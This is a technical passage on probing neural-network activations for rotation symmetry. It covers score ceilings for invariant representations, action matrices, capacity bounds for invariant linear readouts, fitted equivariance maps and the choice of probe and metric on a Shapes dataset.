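Weighting the last column by the shares gives an overall accuracy of 3,599/4,096, or 87.9%. A probe that always output "no" would score 87.5%. Knowing the orbit perfectly raises accuracy by less than half a percentage point because it changes the best answer only when there are three or four copies.

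The F1 score depends heavily on the threshold, the probability above which the probe says yes. In terms of counts, F1 is 2tp/(2tp + fp + fn), where tp is the number of correct yes answers, fp the number of wrong ones and fn the number of true cases missed. Out of 4,096 typical images, 1,695 contain the shape and 512 have it in quarter p. Saying yes whenever the shape is present finds all 512 at the cost of 1,183 false alarms, so

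$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 512}{2 \times 512 + 1183} = 0.46$$

No other threshold gives a higher F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that when a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the maximum F1. Here that threshold is 0.23, just below the 1/4 chance of yes for an image with one copy. Accuracy at this threshold is only 71%, well below the accuracy of always answering no.

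At the usual threshold of 0.5, with ties counted as no, the probe predicts yes only for images with three or four copies. It correctly identifies 22 of the 512 true cases, and its F1 score is 0.08. If ties count as yes, the score rises to 0.40, because the images with two copies are all ties. A real probe's estimates for those images would scatter around 0.5, so its score could fall anywhere between the two values. Two probes on the same invariant activations could therefore get very different F1 scores even if neither has detected any information about position.

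The same method gives ceilings for the other families. The table applies when the whole image turns, as it appears to in Erdogan and Lucic's dataset.

| Tasks | Accuracy, always no | Best accuracy | Best F1 | F1 at threshold 0.5, ties as no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 58.6% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SP | 87.5% | 87.9% | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| SO, four orientations | 89.7% | 89.7% | 0.40 | 0 |
| SO, two orientations | 79.3% | 79.3% | 0.67 | 0 |
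| SPO, four orientations | 96.9% | 96.9% | 0.40 | 0 |
| SPO, two orientations | 93.8% | 93.8% | 0.42 | 0 |

The SO row for two orientations has the least bad F1 score because the orientation is easier to guess. A rectangle that is present has a 1/2 chance of being horizontal, while a C has only a 1/4 chance of opening to the right. The higher score is not evidence that the activations encode the rectangle's direction.

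### Datasets that favour some rotations

The ceilings largely disappear if the probing images are all upright. Only one rotation of each image then occurs, so knowing the orbit identifies the exact image, except for a few pictures made only of rectangles and diagonal lines. The ceiling for SP rises above 99.8%, even though the activations are just as invariant as before. If 70% of the images are upright and each of the other three rotations makes up 10%, the ceiling is about 93%. A high SP score therefore proves that a representation isn't invariant only if the probing set contains all four rotations in equal numbers.

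In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) measure a dataset's imbalance by rotating a random half of the images by random amounts and training a classifier to tell them from the rest. If all rotations were equally likely in the original dataset, no classifier can beat 50% accuracy on new images. If every picture occurs at only one of four possible angles, the limit is 87.5%, because a quarter of the random rotations are by 0° and change nothing. They found that several standard datasets of molecules and three-dimensional objects were far from balanced. For the Shapes images, the researcher can easily correct an imbalance by including all four rotations of every image. All four should go in the same set, either training or test, so that the probe can't benefit from having seen another rotation of a test image.

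A network with built-in symmetry can do poorly on a task even when the image contains enough information for it to succeed. In one of Wang and colleagues' 2023 experiments, a robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of the workspace were different shades of grey, so a network with built-in left-right symmetry could in principle tell them apart by shade. It succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network, which could tell left from right directly.

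### Interpreting a low score

An invariant representation should score well on S tasks and close to the ceilings above on SP and SO tasks. This pattern is not a defect if the network only has to name the shapes. Erdogan and Lucic trained the latents of a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions) to be invariant. As they had expected, the latents did well on S tasks and worse on the rest.

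This pattern doesn't prove invariance, because activations that encoded only the number of copies of each shape, and nothing about layout, would also produce high S scores and low SP scores. The invariant layout tasks can distinguish the two cases. If an image has two rectangles, they are in opposite corners in two of the six possible placements, so a probe that had only the counts would face a 1/3 chance that the answer is yes. By the same kind of calculation as before, its best F1 score on the opposite-corners task would be 0.56. A probe on a representation that kept the whole orbit could reach 1.00.

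The two-orientation shapes can reveal a weaker symmetry, in which the activations change under quarter turns but not under half turns. A probe could then distinguish a horizontal rectangle from a vertical one without error, but it couldn't distinguish a C that opens to the right from one that opens to the left. High SO scores for the rectangle and diagonal line and low scores for the other six shapes would suggest this symmetry, but averaging over all 28 SO tasks would hide the difference.

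All these ceilings apply only if the activations are exactly invariant to rotation. In a trained network, the activations for an image and its rotated copy usually differ at least slightly, and a probe with large enough weights can exploit a small difference if it is consistent. A score far above the ceiling rules out exact invariance, but the activations may still be almost the same for every rotation. Comparing the activations for an image and its rotated copies shows how large the differences are.

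### When to ask a question that rotation changes

Non-invariant tasks are appropriate when the network needs the information they test for. Erdogan and Lucic's base networks had to reconstruct each picture at its input angle, so a low SP score on their middle layer couldn't be explained by harmless invariance. To the extent that the network reconstructs its pictures correctly, the layer must contain the information, and a low score would mean that the probe couldn't use it.

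The same is true when a label depends on direction. A digit classifier must distinguish a 6 from a 9, and a robot that sorts objects to the left and right must distinguish the two sides. In another of Wang and colleagues' 2023 experiments, a robot had to either stack objects, which works the same way in a mirror image, or sort them. If stacking made up a share c of the tasks, a policy with built-in left-right symmetry could succeed at most 0.5 + 0.5c of the time. Its measured success rate closely followed this limit as c changed, while an ordinary network's stayed about the same.

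In other datasets, the orientation is only a convention. Lawrence and colleagues give the example of crystal structures, which researchers draw at standard angles for reasons unrelated to the material. To check whether orientation matters for a given label, they propose training a predictor on the orientation alone and comparing its error with and without random rotations, which destroy that information. If the error is much smaller without the rotations, the orientation carries information about the label, and discarding it would probably do harm. But the test can't distinguish a meaningful direction from a habit of the people who made the dataset, such as photographing one kind of object on its side.

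In their tests on photographs of galaxies and blood cells, Erdogan and Lucic used only labels that rotations and reflections leave unchanged. A galaxy has no top or bottom, and its angle in the picture depends on how the telescope was pointing, so a low score on a task about that angle would not be a problem for a network that classifies galaxies. The task could still be a useful diagnostic, because a high score on a balanced set of images would show that the network's activations retain the angle even though its labels don't require it.

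## What a linear probe can read from equivariant activations

Position and orientation tasks need activations that change when the image turns. Erdogan and Lucic write ψ(x) for the activations that a layer computes for an image x, and they assume that a rotation g acts on these activations through an action matrix, at least approximately:

$$\psi(gx) \approx \rho(g)\,\psi(x)$$

When this holds exactly, the action matrices alone determine a good deal about what linear probes can do.

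### Rotated copies of a detector

The simplest action matrices only reorder neurons. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes an example from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Ten of its neurons are rotated copies of the same curve detector, and each responds to a curved edge in a different orientation. If the image turns around the point that the detectors cover, each copy's response moves to another copy.

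Four detectors spaced 90° apart make a simpler example for C4. Suppose they respond to curves that open to the right, up, left and down, in that order, and that a curve opening to the right produces the activations (1, 0.2, 0, 0.2). After a quarter turn anticlockwise the curve opens upwards, and the activations are (0.2, 1, 0.2, 0). Every list of four responses moves along one place in the same way, so

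$$\rho(r) = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&1\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Ten evenly spaced copies are 36° apart, so a quarter turn is two and a half steps, and no reordering of the ten detectors matches it exactly. Olah and colleagues call the equivariance in real networks approximate, and they found families with "holes" where a rotated copy is missing. In the middle layers of InceptionV1, rotated copies become less common and pairs of left-right mirror images become frequent, so a layer may have a good action matrix for a reflection and a poor one for a quarter turn.

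### One probe gives a probe for every rotated task

Suppose a linear probe with weights w and constant b answers a task t. The rotated task gt asks the same question about the image with g undone, so we can answer it by applying the old probe to ψ(g⁻¹x). Equivariance turns this into a probe on ψ(x) itself:

$$w\cdot\psi(g^{-1}x) + b = w\cdot\rho(g^{-1})\psi(x) + b = \left(\rho(g^{-1})^{\top}w\right)\cdot\psi(x) + b$$

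The new weights are ρ(g⁻¹)ᵀw, and the constant stays the same. If the action matrices are orthogonal, meaning that they preserve lengths and angles, the new weights are ρ(g)w. Reordering matrices are orthogonal, so in the example with four detectors, the weights (2, −1, 0, −1) for "opens to the right" become (−1, 2, −1, 0) for "opens upwards".

The new probe gives the image gx the same score that the old probe gave x, and the correct answer for gx on the new task is the same as for x on the old task. If the dataset contains every rotation equally often, both probes therefore give the same numbers of correct and incorrect answers and have the same F1 score. The argument also works in reverse, so all tasks in an orbit have the same best possible F1 score. With exactly equivariant activations, the 180 Shapes tasks have at most 52 different best F1 scores.

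A spread of scores within an orbit points to broken equivariance or unbalanced data. For example, if a layer encodes only the top-left quarter of the image, a probe could answer SP(C, top left) perfectly but would learn nothing useful about a C in the other three quarters. This layer has no action matrix, because two images that differ only at the top right have the same activations until a quarter turn anticlockwise moves the difference to the top left. In general, a transformation has a well-defined effect on the activations exactly when images with equal activations still have equal activations after the transformation (Sun, 2026, *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*).

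Sampling noise also spreads the scores within an orbit. In a test set of 2,000 images, an SPO task for a four-orientation shape has about 62 yes answers. A recall of 80% then has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so chance could easily explain differences of that size between tasks. Including all four rotations of every image removes this noise. If the action matrices are orthogonal and the researcher fits logistic probes with a penalty on the squared size of the weights, the fitted probes for an orbit are exact transformed copies of one another. Their scores can differ only because of rounding or incomplete training, so a larger gap shows that no orthogonal action matrix relates the activations. Equal scores are weaker evidence, because four unrelated groups of neurons could support four equally good probes.

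### Shape tasks use only the fixed subspace

An S task has the same answer for every rotation of an image. A linear probe that answers it perfectly must put all the activation vectors from an orbit on the same side of a flat boundary. Farrell, Bordelon and colleagues proved in *Capacity of Group-Invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations* (2021) that such a probe exists exactly when a flat boundary separates the averages of the orbits.

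To prove one direction, we leave out the constant b for now and label each image y = +1 for yes and y = −1 for no. A probe is right about x when y(w·ψ(x)) is positive. If it is right about all four rotations of x, the average of these four positive numbers is also positive, so the probe is right about the average of the four activation vectors.

For the other direction, let A be the average of the action matrices:

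$$A = \tfrac14\left(\rho(e) + \rho(r) + \rho(r^2) + \rho(r^3)\right)$$

The average of an orbit is Aψ(x). Suppose w separates these averages, and take the new weights Aᵀw. For any rotation g, their score on the rotated image is

$$(A^{\top}w)\cdot\rho(g)\psi(x) = w\cdot A\,\rho(g)\,\psi(x) = w\cdot A\,\psi(x)$$

The last step holds because multiplying the four matrices in A by ρ(g) only reorders them. Every image in the orbit therefore gets the score that w gave the orbit's average, which was on the correct side.

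The action matrices leave the vector Aψ(x) unchanged, so it lies in the fixed subspace, and an invariant linear probe can use only what is in that subspace. The dimension of the fixed subspace, N₀, is the average trace of the action matrices (the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries). For the four curve detectors, the traces are 4, 0, 0 and 0, so N₀ = 1. The probe can therefore use only the sum of the four responses, which indicates that a curve is present but not its direction.

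A layer can hold plenty of information outside the fixed subspace that a linear probe cannot use for an S task. Suppose a layer has two activations that rotate with the image like the coordinates of a point. The four rotations of a C produce the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and those of a T produce the same points at twice the distance from the origin. That distance distinguishes the shapes, but both orbits average to (0, 0), so no straight line separates them. The traces of the four rotations are 2, 0, −2 and 0, so N₀ = 0. A non-linear probe could solve the task by adding the squares of the two activations.

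The averaging argument also applies to logistic probes that make mistakes. The cross-entropy loss is convex, so on balanced data, replacing w with Aᵀw never increases the loss. Training on the C and the T therefore drives both weights to zero. The line x + y = 1.5 would classify 75% of the points correctly by cutting off two of the four T points, but a fully trained logistic probe will not learn this line, because its accuracy above chance depends on treating rotations of the same image differently.

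### How many labelings a probe can separate

Farrell and colleagues also counted how many tasks the fixed subspace can support. Take P orbits and consider every way of labeling them yes or no, which gives 2ᴾ labelings. If the orbit averages are in general position, meaning that no accidental linear relationships hold among them, the fraction that a linear probe without a constant can separate is

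$$f(P,N_0) = 2^{1-P}\sum_{k=0}^{N_0-1}\binom{P-1}{k}$$

Cover published this formula in 1965 for single points; here orbits replace points, and N₀, the dimension of the fixed subspace, replaces the number of activations. For eight orbits and a fixed subspace of four dimensions, the sum is 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64. A linear probe can therefore separate 64/128 = 1/2 of the labelings, or 128 of 256, however many activations the layer has.

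Adding the constant b has the same effect as adding an activation that always equals 1. Rotation doesn't change that activation, so the constant adds one dimension to the fixed subspace and the fraction becomes f(P, N₀ + 1). In the example, the fraction rises from 50% to 99/128, or 77%.

| Fixed dimensions, eight orbits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a constant | 0.8% | 6.3% | 22.7% | 50.0% | 77.3% | 93.8% | 99.2% | 100% |
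| With a constant | 6.3% | 22.7% | 50.0% | 77.3% | 93.8% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |

The formula describes arbitrary labelings, and "contains a C" is not arbitrary. The Shapes images form 4,090 orbits when the whole picture is rotated. Even if all 256 activations of a layer were invariant, a probe with a constant could separate only half of all labelings of 514 orbits, and for 4,090 orbits the fraction is practically zero. Spare dimensions therefore can't explain a probe that gets an S task right on all of the orbits. The network must have arranged the fixed subspace so that images with a C lie on one side of a hyperplane.

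The same theory applies to image shifts in convolutional networks. Each filter produces a map of responses, and shifting the image moves the whole map, so the only dimension of the map that stays fixed is its average over all positions. A linear probe on a layer with N filters can therefore separate half the labelings of about 2N orbits, even though the layer has many more than N activations. Farrell and colleagues tested this by training logistic classifiers, on 100 random labelings at a time, to read from VGG-11, a network trained on small photographs, and from a layer with random weights. They modified both so that shifts wrap around at the image edges. The fraction of labelings that the classifiers separated matched the formula.

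This also explains when it is safe to average a map over its positions, as Alain and Bengio did to keep their probes small. If shifting the image doesn't change its label and the layer is exactly shift-equivariant, averaging doesn't affect which labelings a linear probe can fit. But according to the theory of Farrell and colleagues, max pooling over two-by-two blocks of positions can cut the number of orbits a probe can handle to as little as a quarter.

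### Orientation tasks and frequency

SO tasks need activations outside the fixed subspace, and some questions about orientation need more of them than others. To set position aside, suppose we sum the activations over the four quarters of the image. For a single shape turned by an angle θ, any function of θ is then a weighted sum of four patterns.

| Pattern | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Frequency |
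|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| cos θ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| sin θ | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| cos 2θ | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

A pattern's frequency is the number of cycles it completes in a full turn. Patterns of frequency 0 make up the fixed subspace. The two patterns of frequency 1 rotate into each other, and a quarter turn reverses the sign of cos 2θ, which has frequency 2.

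If the layer has only frequencies 0 and 1, the pair (cos θ, sin θ) places the four orientations at the corners of a square. A straight line can separate any one corner from the other three, so a linear probe can tell whether a C opens to the right by checking whether cos θ is above 0.5. But it can't tell whether the C opens sideways (right or left) or vertically (up or down), because each class is a pair of opposite corners, an arrangement known as exclusive-or. For any weights, the scores of the right and left corners add up to 2b, where b is the probe's bias, and so do the scores of the up and down corners. If the probe scored right and left positive and up and down negative, 2b would have to be both positive and negative. If the activations also include cos 2θ, a probe can use its sign, which is positive for sideways openings and negative for vertical ones.

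The activations of four rotated detectors can still lack some frequencies. With the activations (1, 0.2, 0, 0.2) for a curve opening to the right, the weights (1, −1, 1, −1) give 0.6 for right and left and −0.6 for up and down. If the detectors respond more broadly, the same curve might give (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5). The activations for right and left then add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do those for up and down, so the exclusive-or problem returns. The next layer can fix this by subtracting 0.5 from each response and replacing negative results with zero. A curve opening to the right then gives (0.5, 0, 0, 0), and each orientation has its own neuron. A linear probe on this layer can separate right and left from up and down, which a probe on the earlier layer couldn't, even though the network has gained no information about the image.

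Each of the 28 SO tasks in the Shapes set tests for a single orientation. Frequency 1 is enough for the six shapes with four orientations when each image contains one copy of the shape. It does not help with the rectangle or the diagonal line, because they look the same after a half turn, while cos θ and sin θ change sign. Any orientation signal for these two shapes must therefore have frequency 2. High SO scores for the other six shapes and low scores for these two would suggest that the layer lacks frequency 2.

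Several copies of a shape cause another problem if they turn separately and the activations are summed over them. With only frequencies 0 and 1, an image with one C opening right and another opening left gives (2, 0, 0), and so does an image with one opening up and another opening down. No probe can tell the two images apart, although the correct answers to SO(C, opening right) differ. Adding frequency 2 solves this, because the number of copies opening right equals a quarter of the first total, plus half the total of cos θ, plus a quarter of the total of cos 2θ. Both a right-opening and a left-opening C appear in 1.1% of images, or about one in eleven of those where the answer is yes. When the whole image turns, all the copies point the same way, so they can't cancel.

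The same analysis applies to position, since the four quarters of the image are also the corners of a square. A linear probe can distinguish "top left or not" using frequency 1, but it needs frequency 2 for "top left or bottom right".

Sun measured such frequencies in trained networks, mainly for hue rather than rotation. Hue is a colour's position on the colour wheel, so changing it is also a turn around a circle. The first two frequencies accounted for 84 to 88% of the variation in the activations as a shape's hue went round the wheel. The planes in which the activations turned were nearly the same for different shapes.

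Sun also shows that activations can determine an angle and still have no action matrix. The three numbers (cos h, sin h, cos 2h) determine the hue h. But turning the hue by 45° changes cos 2h into −sin 2h, and no weighted sum of the three numbers equals sin 2h for every hue. With sin 2h as a fourth number, there is an exact matrix for every turn. For quarter turns alone, the original three numbers are enough, because cos 2(h + 90°) = −cos 2h.

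### Fitting an action matrix to a trained network

Nobody gives an ordinary trained network its action matrices, so researchers have to estimate them. According to Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Lenc and Vedaldi fitted maps of this kind between activations in 2015. Erdogan and Lucic fit a single matrix M for the quarter turn and use its powers for the other rotations. They minimise the average of

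$$\left\|\psi(r^p x) - M^p\,\psi(x)\right\|^2$$

over the images and p = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Four quarter turns restore the image, so the term for p = 4 pushes M⁴ towards leaving the activations unchanged. They start M at the identity, which corresponds to invariant activations. For D4 they fit a second matrix for the flip. These matrices later turn the invariant output of their sparse autoencoder to match the input image.

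They report R², the share of the variance in the rotated images' activations that the prediction explains. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average activations scores 0. They compare M with a baseline that predicts the same activations for the rotated image as for the original. The baseline's score measures how close a layer is to invariant. It would be −1 if the activations before and after a turn were unrelated, because the difference between two unrelated vectors has twice the variance of either one.

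The table gives their results for C4. The last two columns, calculated from their R² values, give the share of the baseline's error that M removes: (R² of M − R² of the baseline)/(1 − R² of the baseline).

| Network | R², no change | R², fitted M | Gap closed, C4 | Gap closed, D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN autoencoder, Shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 | 99% | 97% |
| MLP autoencoder, Shapes | 0.668 | 0.998 | 99% | 91% |
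| ViT, Shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 | 62% | 68% |
| Galaxy model | 0.908 | 0.942 | 37% | 38% |
| Blood-cell model | 0.777 | 0.883 | 48% | 42% |

Erdogan and Lucic trained small convolutional (CNN) and fully connected (MLP) autoencoders on randomly rotated Shapes images. For these networks, one matrix predicts nearly everything that a quarter turn does to the middle layer. They also used a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ordinary photographs, without training it further.

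In all three Shapes networks, the fitted matrix M explains more than 97% of the variance in the activations of rotated images. Erdogan and Lucic claim that this is variance caused by rotating the input, but most of it comes from differences between images. In the ViT, predicting that rotation leaves the activations unchanged already explains 95% of the variance. Rotation is responsible for the remaining 5%, and M explains about 62% of that. This estimate is imprecise, because moving M's R² of 0.981 by its stated error of 0.003 changes the share to about 56% or 68%.

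For the galaxy and blood-cell models, the paper claims only that a linear transformation can explain "a large part" of this variance. Even that is generous for the galaxy model, where almost two thirds of the baseline's error remains. Results from the two small autoencoders strongly support the hypothesis that rotation acts on activations through a matrix, but results from the three large pretrained networks support it only partially.

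Even a small share of the variance can matter to a probe with large weights. In the ViT, everything that separates a C at the top left from the same picture turned by 90° lies in the 5% that rotation changes. A high overall R² is therefore weak evidence that M preserves the answers to SP and SO tasks. The probe argument provides a direct check. Undoing one quarter turn is the same as making three more, so a probe with weights w for one task should have the weights (M³)ᵀw for the task rotated by a quarter turn. If M preserves the answers, this calculated probe should score about as well as one trained from scratch on the rotated task.

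### When one matrix doesn't fit

A poor fit can have two causes. The layer may have discarded information that becomes relevant after the turn, as with the layer that encodes only the top-left quarter. Or the new activations may be predictable from the old ones, but not by a matrix. Sun points out that the leftover error of a fitted matrix is the sum of the errors from both causes, so it can't show how much is due to each.

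Schlesinger and colleagues give an example of the latter kind, a layer that contains squares of sums. For instance, suppose a quarter turn changes two numbers (a, b) into (−b, a), and the layer outputs a, b and (a + b)². After the turn, the last output is (a − b)². One can calculate it from the old a and b, so no information is lost, but it isn't a weighted sum of the old outputs. Such a layer also breaks the rule that tasks in one orbit are equally easy. A linear probe can read whether (a + b)² is above 1 directly from the last output, but it can't determine whether (a − b)² is above 1, which is the rotated task.

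*SEIS* (2026) defines a layer as equivariant if a linear operator relates the activations before and after the transformation. Schlesinger and colleagues tested for equivariance without fitting a map. For small discrete cases, they used normalised mutual information, which is 1 when the activations before and after a turn determine each other completely. They ran all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels through a filter that detects left-right changes in brightness. The result was 1 for a half turn, which reverses the sign of the filter's responses, and 0.195 for a quarter turn. A method that assumed the responses moved with the pixels would have given a large error for the half turn too.

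Mutual information is impractical for real layers, which have too many possible activation vectors. For these, Schlesinger and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among a layer's activations for a set of images before and after the images are rotated. Orthogonal action matrices leave these similarities unchanged and give a CKA of 1. In a test with squared activations, no action matrix existed and fitted maps left errors of around 0.7, even though no information was lost. CKA was 0.74, compared with 0.007 for a filter without the symmetry. Across six tasks, including image recognition and predicting fluid flow, training on rotated data usually raised the CKA of a network's last layer, but colouring grey images was an exception. CKA can't replace probing because an invariant layer also has a CKA of 1, whether or not it contains information about orientation.

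Sun scores a fitted map by its effect on something that reads the activations, such as a classifier or a probe. If F is that reader's output, G the map, z the activations and z′ the real activations after the transformation, the score is

$$T = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|F(Gz) - F(z')\|}{\text{average of } \|F(z) - F(z')\|}$$

A score of 1 means the map has the same effect as transforming the image, and 0 means it is no better than leaving the activations alone. Sun requires every evaluation to include a comparison with unchanged activations, because copying the activations looks like success when a transformation barely changes them. A variant of the score uses root-mean-square errors, and the R² values of Erdogan and Lucic can be converted to it by treating the activations themselves as the output. This gives 0.91 for the CNN, 0.38 for the ViT and 0.21 for the galaxy model.

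Sun found that, for changes of hue in real photographs, a single linear map works less well in deeper layers. Its score in ResNet-50 fell from 0.60 at the first of four depths to 0.10 at the last. In a ViT of the same size as Erdogan and Lucic's, it fell from 0.64 to 0.21 over the first three depths. The decline appeared in all four networks, and also when the image was blurred instead of recoloured. If image rotation behaves the same way, a matrix fitted at one layer is weak evidence about the next, but Sun's results for hue don't establish that rotation does.

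Measures based only on geometry can also mislead. In 15 of the 42 combinations of layer and transformation that Sun tested, a random orthogonal matrix scored best on a measure of how well predicted changes line up with real ones. But its score on the reader's output was negative every time, which is worse than doing nothing.

Sun's method needs a reader that responds to the transformation. A classifier whose output doesn't change when the image is rotated can't be used to distinguish a good rotation map from a bad one, and Sun excludes such cases instead of scoring them. Probes for SP, SO and SPO tasks would be suitable readers, since their correct answers change when the image is rotated.

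## Training and scoring the probe

Erdogan and Lucic fitted logistic regression, nearest-neighbour and boosted-tree probes to the Shapes tasks. They report the results for the boosted trees, which scored best overall.

Their logistic probe used a learning rate of 0.001 and a penalty of 0.0001 on the squared weights. The nearest-neighbour probe has no weights. It stores the activation vectors of the training images, finds the 16 closest to a new image's vector, and predicts their majority label. This allows a boundary of any shape, but the distance also depends on activations irrelevant to the task, such as those that encode the other three quarters. The probe also has trouble with rare answers. In an SPO task where 3.1% of the answers are yes, 16 random neighbours include an average of 0.5 yes labels, but a majority requires nine.

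The boosted trees come from the software package XGBoost. Each tree compares one activation at a time with a threshold. The result determines the next comparison, and after at most six comparisons the tree outputs a number. XGBoost fits 100 trees in succession, each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and multiplies each tree's output by a learning rate of 0.3. The sum of the scaled outputs then goes through the same function σ as in the logistic probe. Erdogan and Lucic fitted only logistic probes for the galaxy and blood-cell photographs, so those scores aren't directly comparable with the ones for Shapes.

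### What a stronger probe can compute for itself

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, mixed two hidden numbers a and b, each either +1 or −1, into 64 activations. The probes had to tell whether a and b were equal (the exclusive-or problem). A linear probe got 50.1% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on equal pairs and on unequal pairs), while a quadratic probe got 100%. The quadratic probe can multiply activations, so it can compute the product ab, which is 1 when the numbers are equal and −1 when they differ. The activations contained both numbers, but the probe computed the comparison.

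The same thing can happen with the Shapes tasks. Suppose a network stores the upright version of the picture and, separately, the number of quarter turns. The rotated picture has a C at the top left if the upright version has one there and there was no turn, or if the upright version has one at the top right and there was one anticlockwise turn, and so on. If these are the only two turns and there is a single C in one of these two corners, this is exclusive-or again, so no linear probe can solve SP(C, top left) perfectly. A tree can, by checking the turn and then the matching corner. A high XGBoost score therefore doesn't show that the network itself computed where the C is in the rotated picture. Reporting the logistic score as well takes almost no extra work, and a large gap between the two scores suggests that the probe is computing part of the answer.

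Polynomial probes can measure this extra work by their degree. In Lee and Kondor's circular N-parity test, the correct answer alternates between yes and no around a circle, and the yes-no pattern repeats N times. For example, telling a C that opens sideways from one that opens vertically is the case N = 2. For every N from 2 to 8, polynomials of degree N − 1 stayed at chance, while those of degree N scored at least 0.985.

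A quadratic probe can also use differences in spread between classes. In *Structure is in the zoom*, Amin (2026) studied recordings from the visual cortex of mice that watched drifting gratings, with the directions of drift sorted into eight classes. After he removed the differences between the average responses to each class, the accuracy of linear decoders fell to chance, about 13%. A quadratic decoder still reached between 21% and 67%, because the trial-to-trial variation in responses depended on the direction.

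### Probes that don't depend on the coordinates

Lee and Kondor also offer a principle for choosing among the stronger probes. A network's last layer turns its activations h into output scores Λh. Replacing h by Bh and Λ by ΛB⁻¹, for any invertible matrix B, leaves every output unchanged. Lee and Kondor prove a converse, that under mild conditions, two networks with identical output scores have final activations that differ only by an invertible matrix, plus a constant shift if the last layer has biases. The network's outputs therefore don't determine a unique set of coordinates for the activations. They conclude that a family of probes should be stable under such changes, meaning that for every probe on the old activations, the family contains one that gives the same scores on the new ones.

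A linear probe with weights w can give the same outputs after an invertible matrix B is applied to the activations h, because w·h equals ((B⁻¹)ᵀw)·(Bh). Nearest-neighbour probes lack this property, since stretching the space can change which vectors are closest. Decision trees lack it too, because a comparison such as "the first activation is above 1" can turn into a condition on a weighted sum of all the activations, which a tree can only approximate in small steps.

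Lee and Kondor then limit complexity by requiring every probe in the family to be a weighted sum of functions from one finite set. The only families that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. In practice the degree has to stay low because the number of coefficients grows quickly. With 256 activations, a linear probe has 257 coefficients and a full quadratic one has 33,153. A smaller quadratic probe, which multiplies two linear scores and adds a third, has about 770 coefficients and is also stable. On a subject-verb agreement task, where the inputs were 60 scores from simpler probes, this smaller probe did better than both the linear and the full quadratic probes. In the largest language model Lee and Kondor tested, it scored 0.955 on a scale where chance is 0.5, compared with 0.872 for the full quadratic probe, which overfitted, and 0.755 for the linear one.

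The argument is exact only for the last layer, and Lee and Kondor say that middle layers may have other symmetries. In Erdogan and Lucic's two small autoencoders, the middle-layer activations go straight into a function that replaces each negative activation with zero. Most changes of coordinates before this step would change the output, but reordering the activations or multiplying them by positive constants would leave it unchanged if the next layer's weights were adjusted to match. Boosted trees are unaffected by either change, so they are a defensible choice for this layer.

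Tree-based probes such as XGBoost have a drawback for studying symmetry. If the activations are exactly equivariant, the action matrices are orthogonal and the data are balanced, logistic and nearest-neighbour probes score the same on every task in an orbit. Trees are guaranteed to do so only if the matrices just reorder activations or flip their signs. Unequal XGBoost scores within an orbit are therefore not evidence of broken equivariance.

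### The score for always saying yes

F1 doesn't reward a probe for always saying no, as accuracy does, but it can reward one for always saying yes. If a share π of the images are yes cases, a probe that always says yes has a precision of π and a recall of 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

Saying yes at random to a fraction q of the images gives 2πq/(π + q), which is always lower than the always-yes score. The always-yes score is therefore the best F1 possible without any information, and it differs greatly between families. The table gives this score for each family, assuming the whole image turns. The last column is for a hypothetical probe that correctly classifies 90% of the yes images and 90% of the no images in every task.

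| Tasks | F1 for always yes | F1 of the 90% probe |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| SP | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| SO, four orientations | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| SO, two orientations | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| SPO, four orientations | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| SPO, two orientations | 0.12 | 0.53 |

The probe is equally good at every task, but its F1 falls from 0.88 to 0.36 because false alarms outnumber correct detections when yes cases are rare. Someone who saw only the F1 scores might conclude that the network encodes shape well and the combination of shape, position and orientation badly. An F1 of 0.6 is almost worthless on an S task but respectable on an SPO task. F1 is a fair way to compare two networks on the same task and images, but comparisons between families should report the floor next to each score.

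A trained probe can score below the floor, which is the score for always predicting yes. In the strictest version of Erdogan and Lucic's comparison, where each probe gets a single number as input, the average S scores range from 0.09 to 0.49 and the SP scores from 0.01 to 0.14. All of these are below the floor, probably because the probes rarely predicted yes. That is normal with a probability threshold of 0.5, the default in XGBoost, but Erdogan and Lucic don't state which threshold they used.

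The threshold should be tuned on a third set of images, separate from those used for fitting and for the final score. Tuning on the test images would inflate the score, especially for SPO tasks, where the choice of threshold can depend on a few dozen yes cases. On the third set, the tuned F1 can't fall below the floor, because a threshold of zero labels every image yes.

### Balanced accuracy and area under the curve

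Balanced accuracy has the same floor on every task, because any probe that ignores its input gets 50%. The imaginary probe in the table gets 90% on every task. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) also has a fixed chance level, 0.5, and it needs no threshold. It is the probability that the probe gives a random yes image a higher score than a random no image, with ties counted as half. Neither measure shows how many of the probe's yes answers are wrong. On an SPO task for a four-orientation shape, more than three quarters of the 90% probe's yes answers are wrong.

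A score above chance on these measures isn't evidence that the activations encode position. For example, if the activations are perfectly invariant to rotation, a probe for SP(C, top left) can still use the number of Cs in the image, because images with more Cs are more likely to have one at the top left. Under the same assumptions as for the earlier ceilings, the number of Cs alone gives an AUROC of 0.87 and a balanced accuracy of up to 83%.

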